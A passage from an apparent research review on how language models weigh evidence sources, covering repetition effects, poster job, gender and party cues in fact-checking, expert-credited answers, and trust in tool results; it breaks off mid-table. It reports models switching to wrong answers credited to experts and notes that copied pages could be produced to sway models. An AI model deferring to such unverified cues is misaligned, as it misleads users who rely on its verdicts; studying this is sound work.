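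Social media users were among the least trusted sources and government agencies the most trusted. Schuster and colleagues next tested whether two users could outweigh an agency, and whether it mattered how the prompt presented them. One table always came from the agency. The other side took one of these forms:

| The users' side | Average change in source preference | Chance that the users' version is true, in the invented example |
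|---|---|---|
| One table from one user | (starting point) | 37% |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | 58% |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | 58% |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | 37% |

The last column shows how a consistent judge would respond under invented assumptions. These are that one of the two versions is true, the agency is right 80% of the time, each user is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. With one user against the agency, the odds on the user's version are (0.7/0.3) / (0.8/0.2) = 0.58, or a 37% chance. A second user multiplies the odds by another 0.7/0.3, to 1.36, or 58%. Whether the two users share a table doesn't affect the odds, and neither does one user posting the same table twice. Other reliabilities would change the percentages, but the two middle rows would still match each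 other, and the last row would still match the first.

The models followed a different pattern. All 13 preferred the users to the agency when two users each had their own table, but the models went back to preferring the agency when the same two users shared a table. When one user appeared twice, all 13 preferred that user, although no additional user had agreed.

These figures roughly separate the effect of repeating the table from that of adding a second user. Repeating the table made a difference of 30.0 points when the user stayed the same and about 28 when there were two users (33.9 minus 6.2). Adding a second user made a difference of 6.2 points when both users shared a table and about 4 when there were two tables (33.9 minus 30.0). The subtractions are approximate because the published averages ignore the direction of each model's change. In both comparisons, the extra table had several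 times the effect of the extra user.

Earlier experiments found that models tend to follow the majority in a prompt, much like the bandwagon effect in people. Schuster and colleagues point out that these experiments didn't separate the effect of a majority from the effect of repetition. If every extra supporter comes with another copy of the claim, a model that responds only to the copies will seem to follow the majority. Repetition could be a simpler explanation for much of the apparent bandwagon behaviour.

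The small effect of the shared table may also be a mistake, because two independent sources are better evidence than one, and the second should count for more than it did. But two sources whose tables match in every field, including eye colour and weight, may well have copied from the same place, and then the second shouldn't count for much.

A further report should count for less the more closely its errors follow those of the first. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate this effect for sources whose individual reports are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and as 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6. Exact copies, such as the repeated tables in Schuster's test, count as one report however many there are.

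Most models preferred an unattributed table that appeared twice to a table from a named source that appeared once, reversing the earlier preference for attributed information. The effect of repetition was stronger when neither table had a source, so naming a source partly counteracted it. Instructions could also weaken the effect, and training removed most of it in one model.

### Repeated words or separate records

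*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) takes these results to suggest that models respond to how often words appear instead of how many independent sources agree. But a second table adds another record with its own heading as well as repeated words, and the models might be responding to the extra record.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this without repeating any text. They gave small open models 160 words from a document that supported one answer to a disputed question, either as a single record or as four 40-word records with the same words in the same order. Splitting the text raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. It still raised the probability when both prompts had the same length and number of slots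 and differed only in how many slots contained text. Models can therefore give a claim more weight just because its support is split into more pieces, which could explain part of the difference between one table and two.

Another experiment suggests that the number of sources sometimes matters more than Schuster's results imply. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models news reports from invented outlets, then asked whether claims about invented people were true. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, which has 14 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. When all three copies came from the same outlet, phi4 still accepted 62%, but Llama accepted none.

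The Llama result is hard to reconcile with Schuster's, because the same model was among the 13 that favoured a user who appeared twice. The question format may explain some of the difference. Schuster's prompts contain two rival versions, and the source preference measure detects small shifts between them. Metales and colleagues ask about a single claim and record only "True" or "False", which can hide such shifts. But the format can't explain why three outlets changed Llama's answers so much more than one did, with identical text each time, so variety among the sources had a large effect, at least for this model.

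The two models accepted fewer claims when shown ten identical reports (44% for Llama and 50% for phi4) than when shown three. Identical text can seem suspicious. When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%.

Copied text is common enough for repetition to matter outside experiments. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated content. So a model that searches the web for a claim may find several pages that all rest on one report, and anyone who wants to spread a false claim can produce such pages.

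### The illusory truth effect

People also rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even without evidence for it. This is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, when college students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to repeated statements, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, known as fluency, as a sign of truth. Schuster and colleagues describe their repetition result as a correlate of this effect and cite a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues in which repetition overrode people's judgement of the source.

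Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the standard repetition experiment on 1,000 people and on GPT-3. Both first rated statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" on how interesting they were, for example. They then rated the truth of a second set that included some of the same statements. On a scale from 1 to 6, earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. For both people and GPT-3, earlier exposure didn't raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness, and it had no effect on truth ratings if the first task had also been to rate truth.

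GPT-3's results are strikingly similar to people's, but the cause may differ. The people had to remember the statements. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the researchers began the second prompt with the earlier statements and its ratings of them.

Later models don't behave alike. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models scroll through five social media feeds that all included the same post. The models then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The researchers asked for all four ratings because familiarity can make people view something more favourably in general, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

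Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated posts 0.98 points higher on truth and raised its ratings on the other three scales by less, which fits the illusory truth effect. Qwen2.5 7B raised its truth ratings by 1.01 points but its importance ratings by 1.18, which looks more like the mere exposure effect. Llama 3.1 8B raised its truth ratings by only 0.10 points and lowered its ratings on the other scales. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

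The first three of these models were also in Schuster's test, where all of them chose the version given by the user who appeared twice. So a model can prefer a repeated version over a competing one and yet, like Llama, hardly change its rating of a repeated statement when there is no competing version. The illusory truth effect is a useful comparison for Schuster's finding but doesn't explain it.

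### Repetition in newer models

Schuster tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), another study of repeated evidence, found that larger models tended to change their answers less than smaller ones. But in Schuster's test, even the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters sided with the repeated user.

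Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on more recent models. In one part of their test, a report appears a second time, then a second speaker passes on the same evidence, and finally the second speaker has separate evidence. Each column below shows the further change in the model's choices, in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning a move towards the version with the added support:

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence |
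|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |

Separate evidence had the most influence on all four models, as it should. Repeating a report had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, but it had a noticeable effect on Claude Opus 4.7. It shifted GPT-6 Sol's judgements against the repeated version, which is also an error, because a copy is no reason to doubt the original.

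These prompts describe where each piece of evidence came from, whereas Schuster's give only a name above a table. The commercial models also ran with their makers' settings, which may have let some of them reason before answering. Any of these differences, or the commercial models' greater ability, could explain why they handled repetition better. Running Schuster's tables on the same four models, with and without written reasoning, would help distinguish between these explanations.

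## Poster profiles attached to political claims

Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, which are neither true nor false, so their results show which sources models prefer but not whether that preference leads to mistakes. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki released a study that attaches invented people to real political claims rated by PolitiFact. They wanted to know whether models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job, and whether post-training causes this.

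### Real claims and invented posters

The claims come from LIAR-PLUS, an extension of the LIAR collection. AlDahoul and Zaki kept only those that PolitiFact had rated clearly true, mostly true or clearly false. They also dropped first-person claims, whose truth can depend on who is speaking.

Each poster's profile is either a bio, such as "Line cook in Columbus. Ohio State grad", or a card with labelled fields, such as "Occupation: Service worker". The lower-status posters are service workers and manual labourers, and the higher-status ones are accountants, executives and physicians. The researchers assign the profiles at random, so a line cook is as likely to post a true claim as an accountant. A poster's job therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 within the experiment and is a distractor, although the models cannot detect this.

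The main measure is the job gap, which is how much more strongly a model leans towards "False" when the poster has a lower-status job. The researchers express it in probit units, which stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1, so a move from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as a move from 50% to 51%. If a model gives "False" a probability of 60.4% for the line cook and 60.0% for the accountant, the job gap is about 0.01. To measure the effect of training, they subtract the base model's job gap from the finished model's.

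### Separating a job effect from noise

Post-training changes a model in many ways, including how it reacts to irrelevant details. Earlier in the project, training had shifted one model's reaction to an emoji for the poster's favourite colour by up to 0.029, as much as it shifted the reaction to the poster's job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore gave their posters a favourite colour, a star sign, a favourite season and a pet preference, and used these as a noise floor. They split the options for each detail into two pairs, such as spring and summer against autumn and winter, and measured how much training changed the model's reaction. This gave twelve comparisons built like the one for jobs.

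They use the spread of those twelve changes to estimate how far a model's reactions drift during training for no meaningful reason. They count a job effect only if its 95% interval stays above zero after they widen it to allow for drift. In one model family the job gap rose by 0.012, but the estimated drift was 0.008. Drift of that size could by itself produce changes of up to about 0.016, so the rise didn't count.

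A model's job gap was also meaningful only if the model passed three checks at every stage of training. It had to put at least half of its probability on the answer words "True" and "False", separate true claims from false ones by at least 0.5 probit units when no account was shown (the minimum discernment), and pass the positive control by showing more doubt about a poster with two earlier posts rated false. Five of the 11 models the researchers tried over the whole project failed a check. One of them, Olmo-3.1 32B, put no more than 3% of its probability on the answer words after training, a problem that would not have been visible from its job gap alone.

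### Six model families

The main comparison covered the base and finished versions of six model families, with 1,792 claims and about 30,000 prompts per version. Two of them, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, use the Allen Institute for AI's open post-training recipe, Tülu-3, or one based on it. OLMo-2 32B is the institute's own model, and Tülu-3 70B starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The other four are Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 27B failed the positive control when the profile was a card.

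With bios, the job gap rose by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B (interval 0.007 to 0.036) and by 0.023 in OLMo-2 (0.002 to 0.044). Near a probability of 50%, each increase amounts to slightly less than one percentage point. The rise did not exceed drift in any of the other families.

The best evidence that the post-training recipe is responsible comes from the two models that share a base. Meta's post-training changed the job gap by −0.002, while Tülu-3 post-training raised it by 0.021. The contrast with the other three families is less clear. Their job gaps also rose, by between 0.003 and 0.012, and although these rises are too small to count, they don't rule out an effect. Other recipes may therefore create a weaker version of the same doubt.

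The result for OLMo-2 also depends on the format. When the profile was a card, OLMo-2's job gap rose by only 0.001, compared with 0.032 for Tülu-3 70B. The OLMo-2 estimates also shrank with each run, from 0.043 on the first 1,000 claims to 0.033 on 792 new ones and 0.023 in the six-family comparison. The researchers chose the 32-billion-parameter model because it was the only one of three sizes to show an effect in the first run. Selecting a result because it stands out tends to exaggerate the effect, so the later, smaller estimates are more believable.

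AlDahoul and Zaki could rule out two innocent explanations for the change. It was about as large when they compared lower-status posters with accountants or executives instead of physicians, or looked only at claims unrelated to health, so the model giving weight to physicians' medical knowledge doesn't explain it. Discernment also improved in all six families, so training hadn't made the models worse at the task and therefore more reliant on irrelevant details.

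### How training reversed the effect of a job

Training might lead a model to judge line cooks' claims as less credible either by making it attend more to jobs or by changing what it infers from them. To find out which, AlDahoul and Zaki examined the internals of OLMo-2 32B using minimal pairs. The poster and claim stay the same, and only the poster's job varies between line cook, warehouse lead, accountant and vice-president of a logistics company.

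A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents its position in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use and add to. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered.

A simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the poster had a lower-status or higher-status job with almost 100% accuracy, both in the base model and after every stage of training. The base model therefore already encoded the job, and training couldn't have made it much easier to detect. However, the classifier did just as well with star signs, which shows that a model can encode a detail without using it.

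To test whether the model uses the job, the researchers averaged the activations for the lower-status versions and subtracted the average for the higher-status ones. The result is a direction, a pattern across the activations that roughly captures what differs inside the model when the accountant becomes a line cook. In a step called steering, they added this direction to the activations while the model judged other claims, and measured whether the probability of "False" changed. Because the prompt stays the same, any change must come from the added direction.

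Adding any direction might change the answer, so the researchers compared the status direction with random directions of the same length. They also ran two checks. As expected, a direction built from true and false claims had a strong effect, and one built from star signs had none.

In the later layers, the status direction moved the base model's answers towards "True" by 0.009 probit units and the finished model's towards "False" by 0.011. Changing the job in the prompt had much the same effect, with a job gap of −0.009 before training and +0.014 after it. This means the base model was slightly more likely to answer "True" when the poster was a line cook, while the finished model was slightly less likely to.

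The reversal happened mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The job gap went from −0.009 to +0.010 at that stage and reached +0.014 by the end of training. The effect of steering grew more gradually, from +0.005 after fine-tuning to +0.009 after DPO and +0.011 in the finished model. Tülu-3 70B showed a similar pattern, and slightly more than half of its increase came from fine-tuning.

AlDahoul and Zaki noticed this reversal by accident while looking through the results of their first round of steering, on 400 claims. The test they had planned for that round narrowly failed, because one of the random directions had a slightly stronger effect than the status direction did at its best layer. They then wrote down which layers they would examine and what they expected to see, and repeated the experiment on 400 new claims. All of their predictions held, which makes the reversal much more credible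 than a pattern picked out after the fact.

Steering shows that the status direction is enough to produce a gap of about the right size, but other parts of the model could also contribute. A stricter test, which the researchers name as the next step, would remove the direction from the activations and see whether the job gap disappears. They also haven't found which training examples caused the reversal. Among the 866,138 conversations used for fine-tuning, they found only 57 cases of a claim attributed to someone with a lower-status job, and no group of conversations that clearly paired such jobs with doubtful replies.

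The poster's job affected the verdicts less than the probabilities. Changing the job changed the verdict in about 2% of comparisons, both before and after training. In the base model, these changes favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points, and in the finished model they roughly cancelled out. A user who saw only "True" or "False" would find that training had removed a small bias towards lower-status posters such as line cooks, but would not see the new bias against them in the probabilities.

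### Seven commercial models

On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran the minimal pairs from both rounds, 800 claims in all, on seven commercial models. In this table, a positive number means more doubt about lower-status posters. The job gap is in points on the 0 to 100 rating scale, except for GPT-4o, which uses probit units. The last column is the percentage-point difference in the share of "False" verdicts.

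| Model | Job gap | 95% interval | "False" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 | −1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.024 | −0.042 to −0.007 | −0.44 |

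None of the seven models judged claims less favourably when they came from lower-status posters. Three appeared to judge them slightly more favourably, but with seven models there is a fair chance that one will stand out by luck. After a correction for this, only Claude Haiku 4.5's difference remained statistically significant.

The positive control, two earlier posts rated false, worked for all seven models on the main measure, so the models were reading the profiles. It raised the rating by 1.3 to 7.0 points, depending on the model, and moved GPT-4o by 0.69 probit units, almost thirty times its job gap. The one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed even with this record, so the last column is weak evidence about the effect of jobs on those three models.

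The intervals show how large an effect the test could have missed. In the finished OLMo-2, lower poster status reduced truth judgements by about half a percentage point. If one rating point is roughly equal to one percentage point, the intervals exclude an effect of that size for all the Claude and GPT models, but not for Gemini.

The models misjudged true claims more because of a general tendency to call claims false than because of the poster's job. With no account shown, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini called 68 to 70% of the true claims false. The researchers had turned reasoning off or set it low, and the prompts asked for an immediate answer, so an assistant that reasons at length or searches the web might do better.

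### The speaker's gender

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, report apparently much larger effects for gender. They showed six models 8,243 statements from LIAR, each with a neutral, a male and a female version of the speaker's job title, such as assembly member, assemblyman and assemblywoman. The share of statements for which the three verdicts did not all match ranged from 9.8% (Qwen-3 14B) to 35.1% (Llama-3.2 3B). Switching from the male to the female title flipped between 6.5% and 23.6% of verdicts.

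Much of this may be chance. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each model five times with its default settings and different random seeds, and default settings usually make a model draw its answer at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 80%, whatever the speaker's gender. Two verdicts will then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the prompts are identical. Measuring how much gender adds would require knowing how often verdicts differ between two runs of the same prompt, which they don't report. AlDahoul and Zaki avoid the problem in OLMo-2 by reading the probabilities directly.

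Llama-3.2 3B's results look a lot like chance. Its verdicts flipped at almost the same rate for all three pairs of titles, between 23.1% and 23.6%. The share of statements with any disagreement, 35.1%, adds no further information because it is always half the sum of the three flip rates. When three true-or-false verdicts aren't all the same, exactly two of the three pairs differ.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random flips should go both ways equally often. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B gave "False" verdicts to male speakers more often than to female ones, by 2.3 percentage points, and Llama-3.2 3B did so by 2.2. Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B gave them to female speakers more often, by less than a point, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference. These effects are much smaller than the flip rates, but three of them are larger than any difference in verdicts that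 AlDahoul and Zaki found for jobs. Those three also fit Schuster's finding that most models slightly favoured women as sources.

Some of the statements are a poor test of gender bias because they are about the speaker. GPT-4.1 Mini judged "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" false when it was attributed to a male US representative or one whose gender wasn't given, but true when it was attributed to a female one. PolitiFact checked this statement as made by one politician, and it becomes a different claim when someone else says it. Another statement, about the accuracy of the speaker's own campaign remarks, is attributed to a "Former Female President", though the United States has never had a female president.

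With GPT-4.1 Mini, the neutral title was the odd one out for 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male title and 3.5% for the female one, an imbalance that chance can't easily explain. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit mentions of gender trigger the model's safety training and make it more consistent. A simpler explanation may be that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" resemble each other more than either resembles "Judge".

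### Party labels

AlDahoul and Zaki also labelled some posters "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican", but only on 552 politically neutral claims, because the label might influence how the model understands a partisan claim. Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B more doubtful of Republicans relative to Democrats by 0.021 and Tülu-3 70B by 0.064, but moved OLMo-2 in the opposite direction by 0.024. In Tülu-3 70B, the change for party was three times as large as the change for jobs.

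Here the recipe doesn't seem to determine the direction. The two models that share a recipe moved in opposite directions, while the two that share a base model moved in the same direction. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers treat the party results as secondary.

Party names can have far larger effects when models judge a statement's stance instead of its truth. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave two GPT and two Llama models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They showed the models each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Telling the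 models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect.

Some of this is reasonable interpretation. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and the party's name is a clue to what it means. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders also reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not to the two centrist parties. The models also reacted to the centre-left party and, in two of the four main analyses, to the centre-right one. That is harder to justify, although even a centrist party's name can help clarify a vague promise. Claims like the one about Connecticut's slot machines leave much less to interpret, which may be one reason why poster details have smaller effects in fact-checking.

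A source's nationality can also matter. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics from four models. According to AlDahoul and Zaki's summary, attributing an identical statement to a different source changed how far the models agreed with it, which is again different from whether they judged it true or false.

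### Assistants that check posts on X

On X, users can reply to a post and ask an assistant, usually Grok, whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million such English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Both assistants were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

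This doesn't show that the assistants were biased against Republicans. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary users have produced the same pattern, and the two groups of accounts posted different things. An assistant that ignored the author would give the same result if the Republican-leaning accounts posted more false claims. Isolating the author's influence would require showing the assistants the same post under different names, as AlDahoul and Zaki did with their invented posters.

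A bias of one or two percentage points, like those in the controlled experiments, would also be hard to detect in this kind of data, because there is so much disagreement about the right answer. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok matched human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

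Even a small bias could affect many people at this scale. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 people in the United States, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Users on X also often have little other information for judging a post. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, X's crowdsourced correction. About 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers usually couldn't check the basis for the verdict.

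An assistant could do harm by trusting a poster too much or too little. Of the posts that Grok judged true or false, it called 51.4% true. If a user asks about an accurate post and the assistant distrusts its author, the answer may replace the user's justified belief with a false one.

### Badges and follower counts

No published experiment appears to have tested how adding an actual badge or tick, with nothing else changed, affects a model's judgements of claims whose truth is known. The bios and cards in AlDahoul and Zaki's study don't include verification status, and Huang and colleagues gave their models only the channels' names. Statements about how AI fact-checkers treat verified accounts are therefore guesses based on other cues.

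Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer the account with more followers, but only for invented facts. AlDahoul and Zaki randomly varied follower counts on PolitiFact claims but report no result for this cue. They plan to publish the score for every prompt, which would let anyone estimate the effect of follower counts without rerunning the models.

A badge test could use the same minimal pairs, with the word "verified" in place of the job. It would also need to vary the prompt's description of the badge, because platforms award badges for different reasons. Douyin's red badge identifies an official or non-profit body, while on X anyone with a paid Premium subscription can apply for a blue tick. If a model gave both badges the same credit, even when the prompt explained how each platform awards them, it would be responding to the word "verified" regardless of what had been verified.

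## Answers credited to experts, majorities or other AI models

The experiments covered so far gave models cues about the account or outlet behind a claim. Researchers have also shown models answers credited to others, such as a panel of experts, most users or another AI model. They tested how readily models follow these answers and whether it matters who supposedly gave them.

### Nine experts on a yes-or-no question

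Bajaj and Tiganj tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ questions come with a passage to read, StrategyQA questions need several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions ask for moral judgements. The researchers added a note to each question saying that 1, 3, 5 or 9 friends, domain experts or other AI models had all given a certain answer. By design, that answer was right half the time.

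This is how often the models agreed with a wrong answer from nine sources, next to how often they were wrong without any note:

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other AI models | No note (range over the four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10.3 to 12.3% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 3.7 to 11.3% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13.3 to 38.3% |

The last column matters because a model that would have been wrong anyway also counts as following the note. On BoolQ, crediting the answer to nine other AI models raised the error rate by only about 5 percentage points, while crediting it to nine experts raised it by about 25. The ETHICS figures are harder to interpret because "wrong" there means disagreeing with the dataset's label on a moral question.

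Nine friends had almost the same influence as nine AI models, with differences of two points or less. The experts' advantage therefore came from their expertise, not from being human. Larger groups had more influence, but a group's label mattered more than its size. Repetition may explain many apparent majority effects, but it can't explain this effect of group size, because the note gives the answer only once, however many people it mentions.

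In a second experiment, one human and one AI model gave opposite answers, and each was right half the time. The models being tested seldom changed their original answers. On BoolQ, they changed about 7% of them when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend. When they changed, they moved to the expert's side 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. They moved to the friend's side only 40%, 38% and 28% of the time, so they sided more often with the AI model than with the friend.

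### What nine experts should be worth

The expert label carried no information here, but the models had no way to detect that. The likelihood ratio shows how much weight real experts would have deserved. A model that answers 88% of BoolQ questions correctly, which is typical of these four, has odds of about 7.3 to 1 that its answer is right. If an expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1, and the model should keep its answer. If a second, independent expert also disagrees, the odds fall to 0.46 to 1, and the model should switch. Nine such experts would have a combined ratio of 4⁹, or about 262,000, and the model should almost always switch.

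By that standard, the models followed the experts too little, though there are good reasons for some resistance. Real experts often share training and sources, so their errors aren't independent. A BoolQ passage also usually contains the answer, so a model can check the experts' answer against the text.

Bajaj and Tiganj could read Llama's answer probabilities directly, and these give a rough idea of the reliability it assigned to each source. On BoolQ, attributing a wrong answer to nine experts raised Llama's log-odds for that answer by 7.97 on average. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2,900, which is what nine independent experts would provide if each were right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for nine AI models and 56% for nine friends. The figure for experts is plausible, while the other two are rather low. However, the calculation assumes that Llama's probabilities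 are well calibrated, and they may be overconfident.

### An expert, a stranger or a majority

A model can resist a wrong answer because the note barely affects it or because it was very sure of the right answer to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate the two. They measure a model's preference for the truth as

S = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

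The model switches to the wrong answer only if the note lowers S by more than its starting value. In an invented example, a model assigns 80% probability to the correct answer and 20% to the wrong one, so S is 1.39. If a note lowers S by 1, the correct answer still has 60% probability and the model keeps it, but a drop of 2 makes the model switch.

The researchers tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model chose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and the researchers kept only the questions the model got right without a note. Any later wrong answer was therefore a change from a correct one rather than an error the model would have made anyway.

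The model changed its choice 55% of the time when an expert endorsed the wrong answer, 46% when a random person did and 21% when a majority did. Notes that described the user as a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, without endorsing an answer, had an effect less than 1% of the time.

The same answer thus had an effect 9 points larger when it was credited to an expert rather than a stranger. These results seem inconsistent with the other study, in which friends had very little influence on the four models. But many of the 56 models are much smaller than those four, and they had no passage to consult, so they may have been easier to sway with any definite answer. The weak effect of a majority is also surprising if models have a strong bandwagon bias, although the wording of the notes may explain some of the difference.

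Among both base and post-trained models, larger ones had a stronger preference for the truth. Larger base models were also slightly more sensitive to the notes, while larger post-trained models were less sensitive. High switching rates in small models are therefore a poor predictor of switching rates in large assistants.

### Human experts and algorithms

Models' stated trust doesn't always match their behaviour. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight gave the experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points depending on the model.

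The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, together with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor half the time. The models now favoured the algorithm. When predicting students' performance, for example, they bet on it 69.9% of the time, although it was the better choice only 50% of the time. When both predictors were algorithms with neutral names, the models didn't favour either name, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference.

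A source's track record should largely override its label, just as a conclusive check should override a verification badge. The larger models came closer to this, and newer models closer still. When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the bets followed the track records much more closely, and the preference for algorithms had shrunk to borderline significance. The trust ratings had also changed. The average gap between humans and algorithms was close to zero, and the models often rated the algorithm higher. Any claim that AI models trust humans more than machines, or the reverse, should therefore include the date of the tests behind it.

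### One text, ten possible authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, studied opinions instead of factual answers. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, once with no author named and once for each of nine supposed authors: a person, a person from each of China, France and the United States, an AI model, and each of the four models by name. The figures below come from this preprint; the final version appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2025.

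When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Crediting a text to an AI model hardly changed this, lowering agreement by less than one point in three of the models and raising it by 0.6 points in o3-mini.

The author's stated nationality mattered more. All four models agreed less with the same texts when they were attributed to "a person from China", and the drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points overall. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

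The models' explanations suggest that they gave low ratings because the statements didn't fit the author's stated nationality, rather than because they distrusted Chinese sources. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwanese independence 85% when "a person" had written it and 0% when the author was from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 did the same with an American author, rating a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA" because the proposal didn't match the American health system.

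In these cases, the models seem to have rated whether the opinion suited the author instead of whether they agreed with it. Germani and Spitale suggest similarly that a model judges the statement by the author's presumed national viewpoint. That is a mistake, because the question was about the statement. It differs from authority bias because the model penalises authors for saying something unexpected, not for lacking standing. On credibility alone, these authors might even deserve more trust, since a person who argues against their own government's position has probably thought about it.

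### Tool results and plain text

AI assistants increasingly get information from tools, such as a searchable database. The tool's answer reaches the model in a specially marked message called a tool result. Models might trust a tool result more than ordinary text, even if it only contains an unchecked note that an AI model wrote earlier.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this on Claude Opus 5 with an artificial task. The model had to give the colour code of an item (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) or abstain. It could see a record or statement that gave a code but had no means of checking it. These are the shares of trials in which it adopted a false code:

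| Where the false code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
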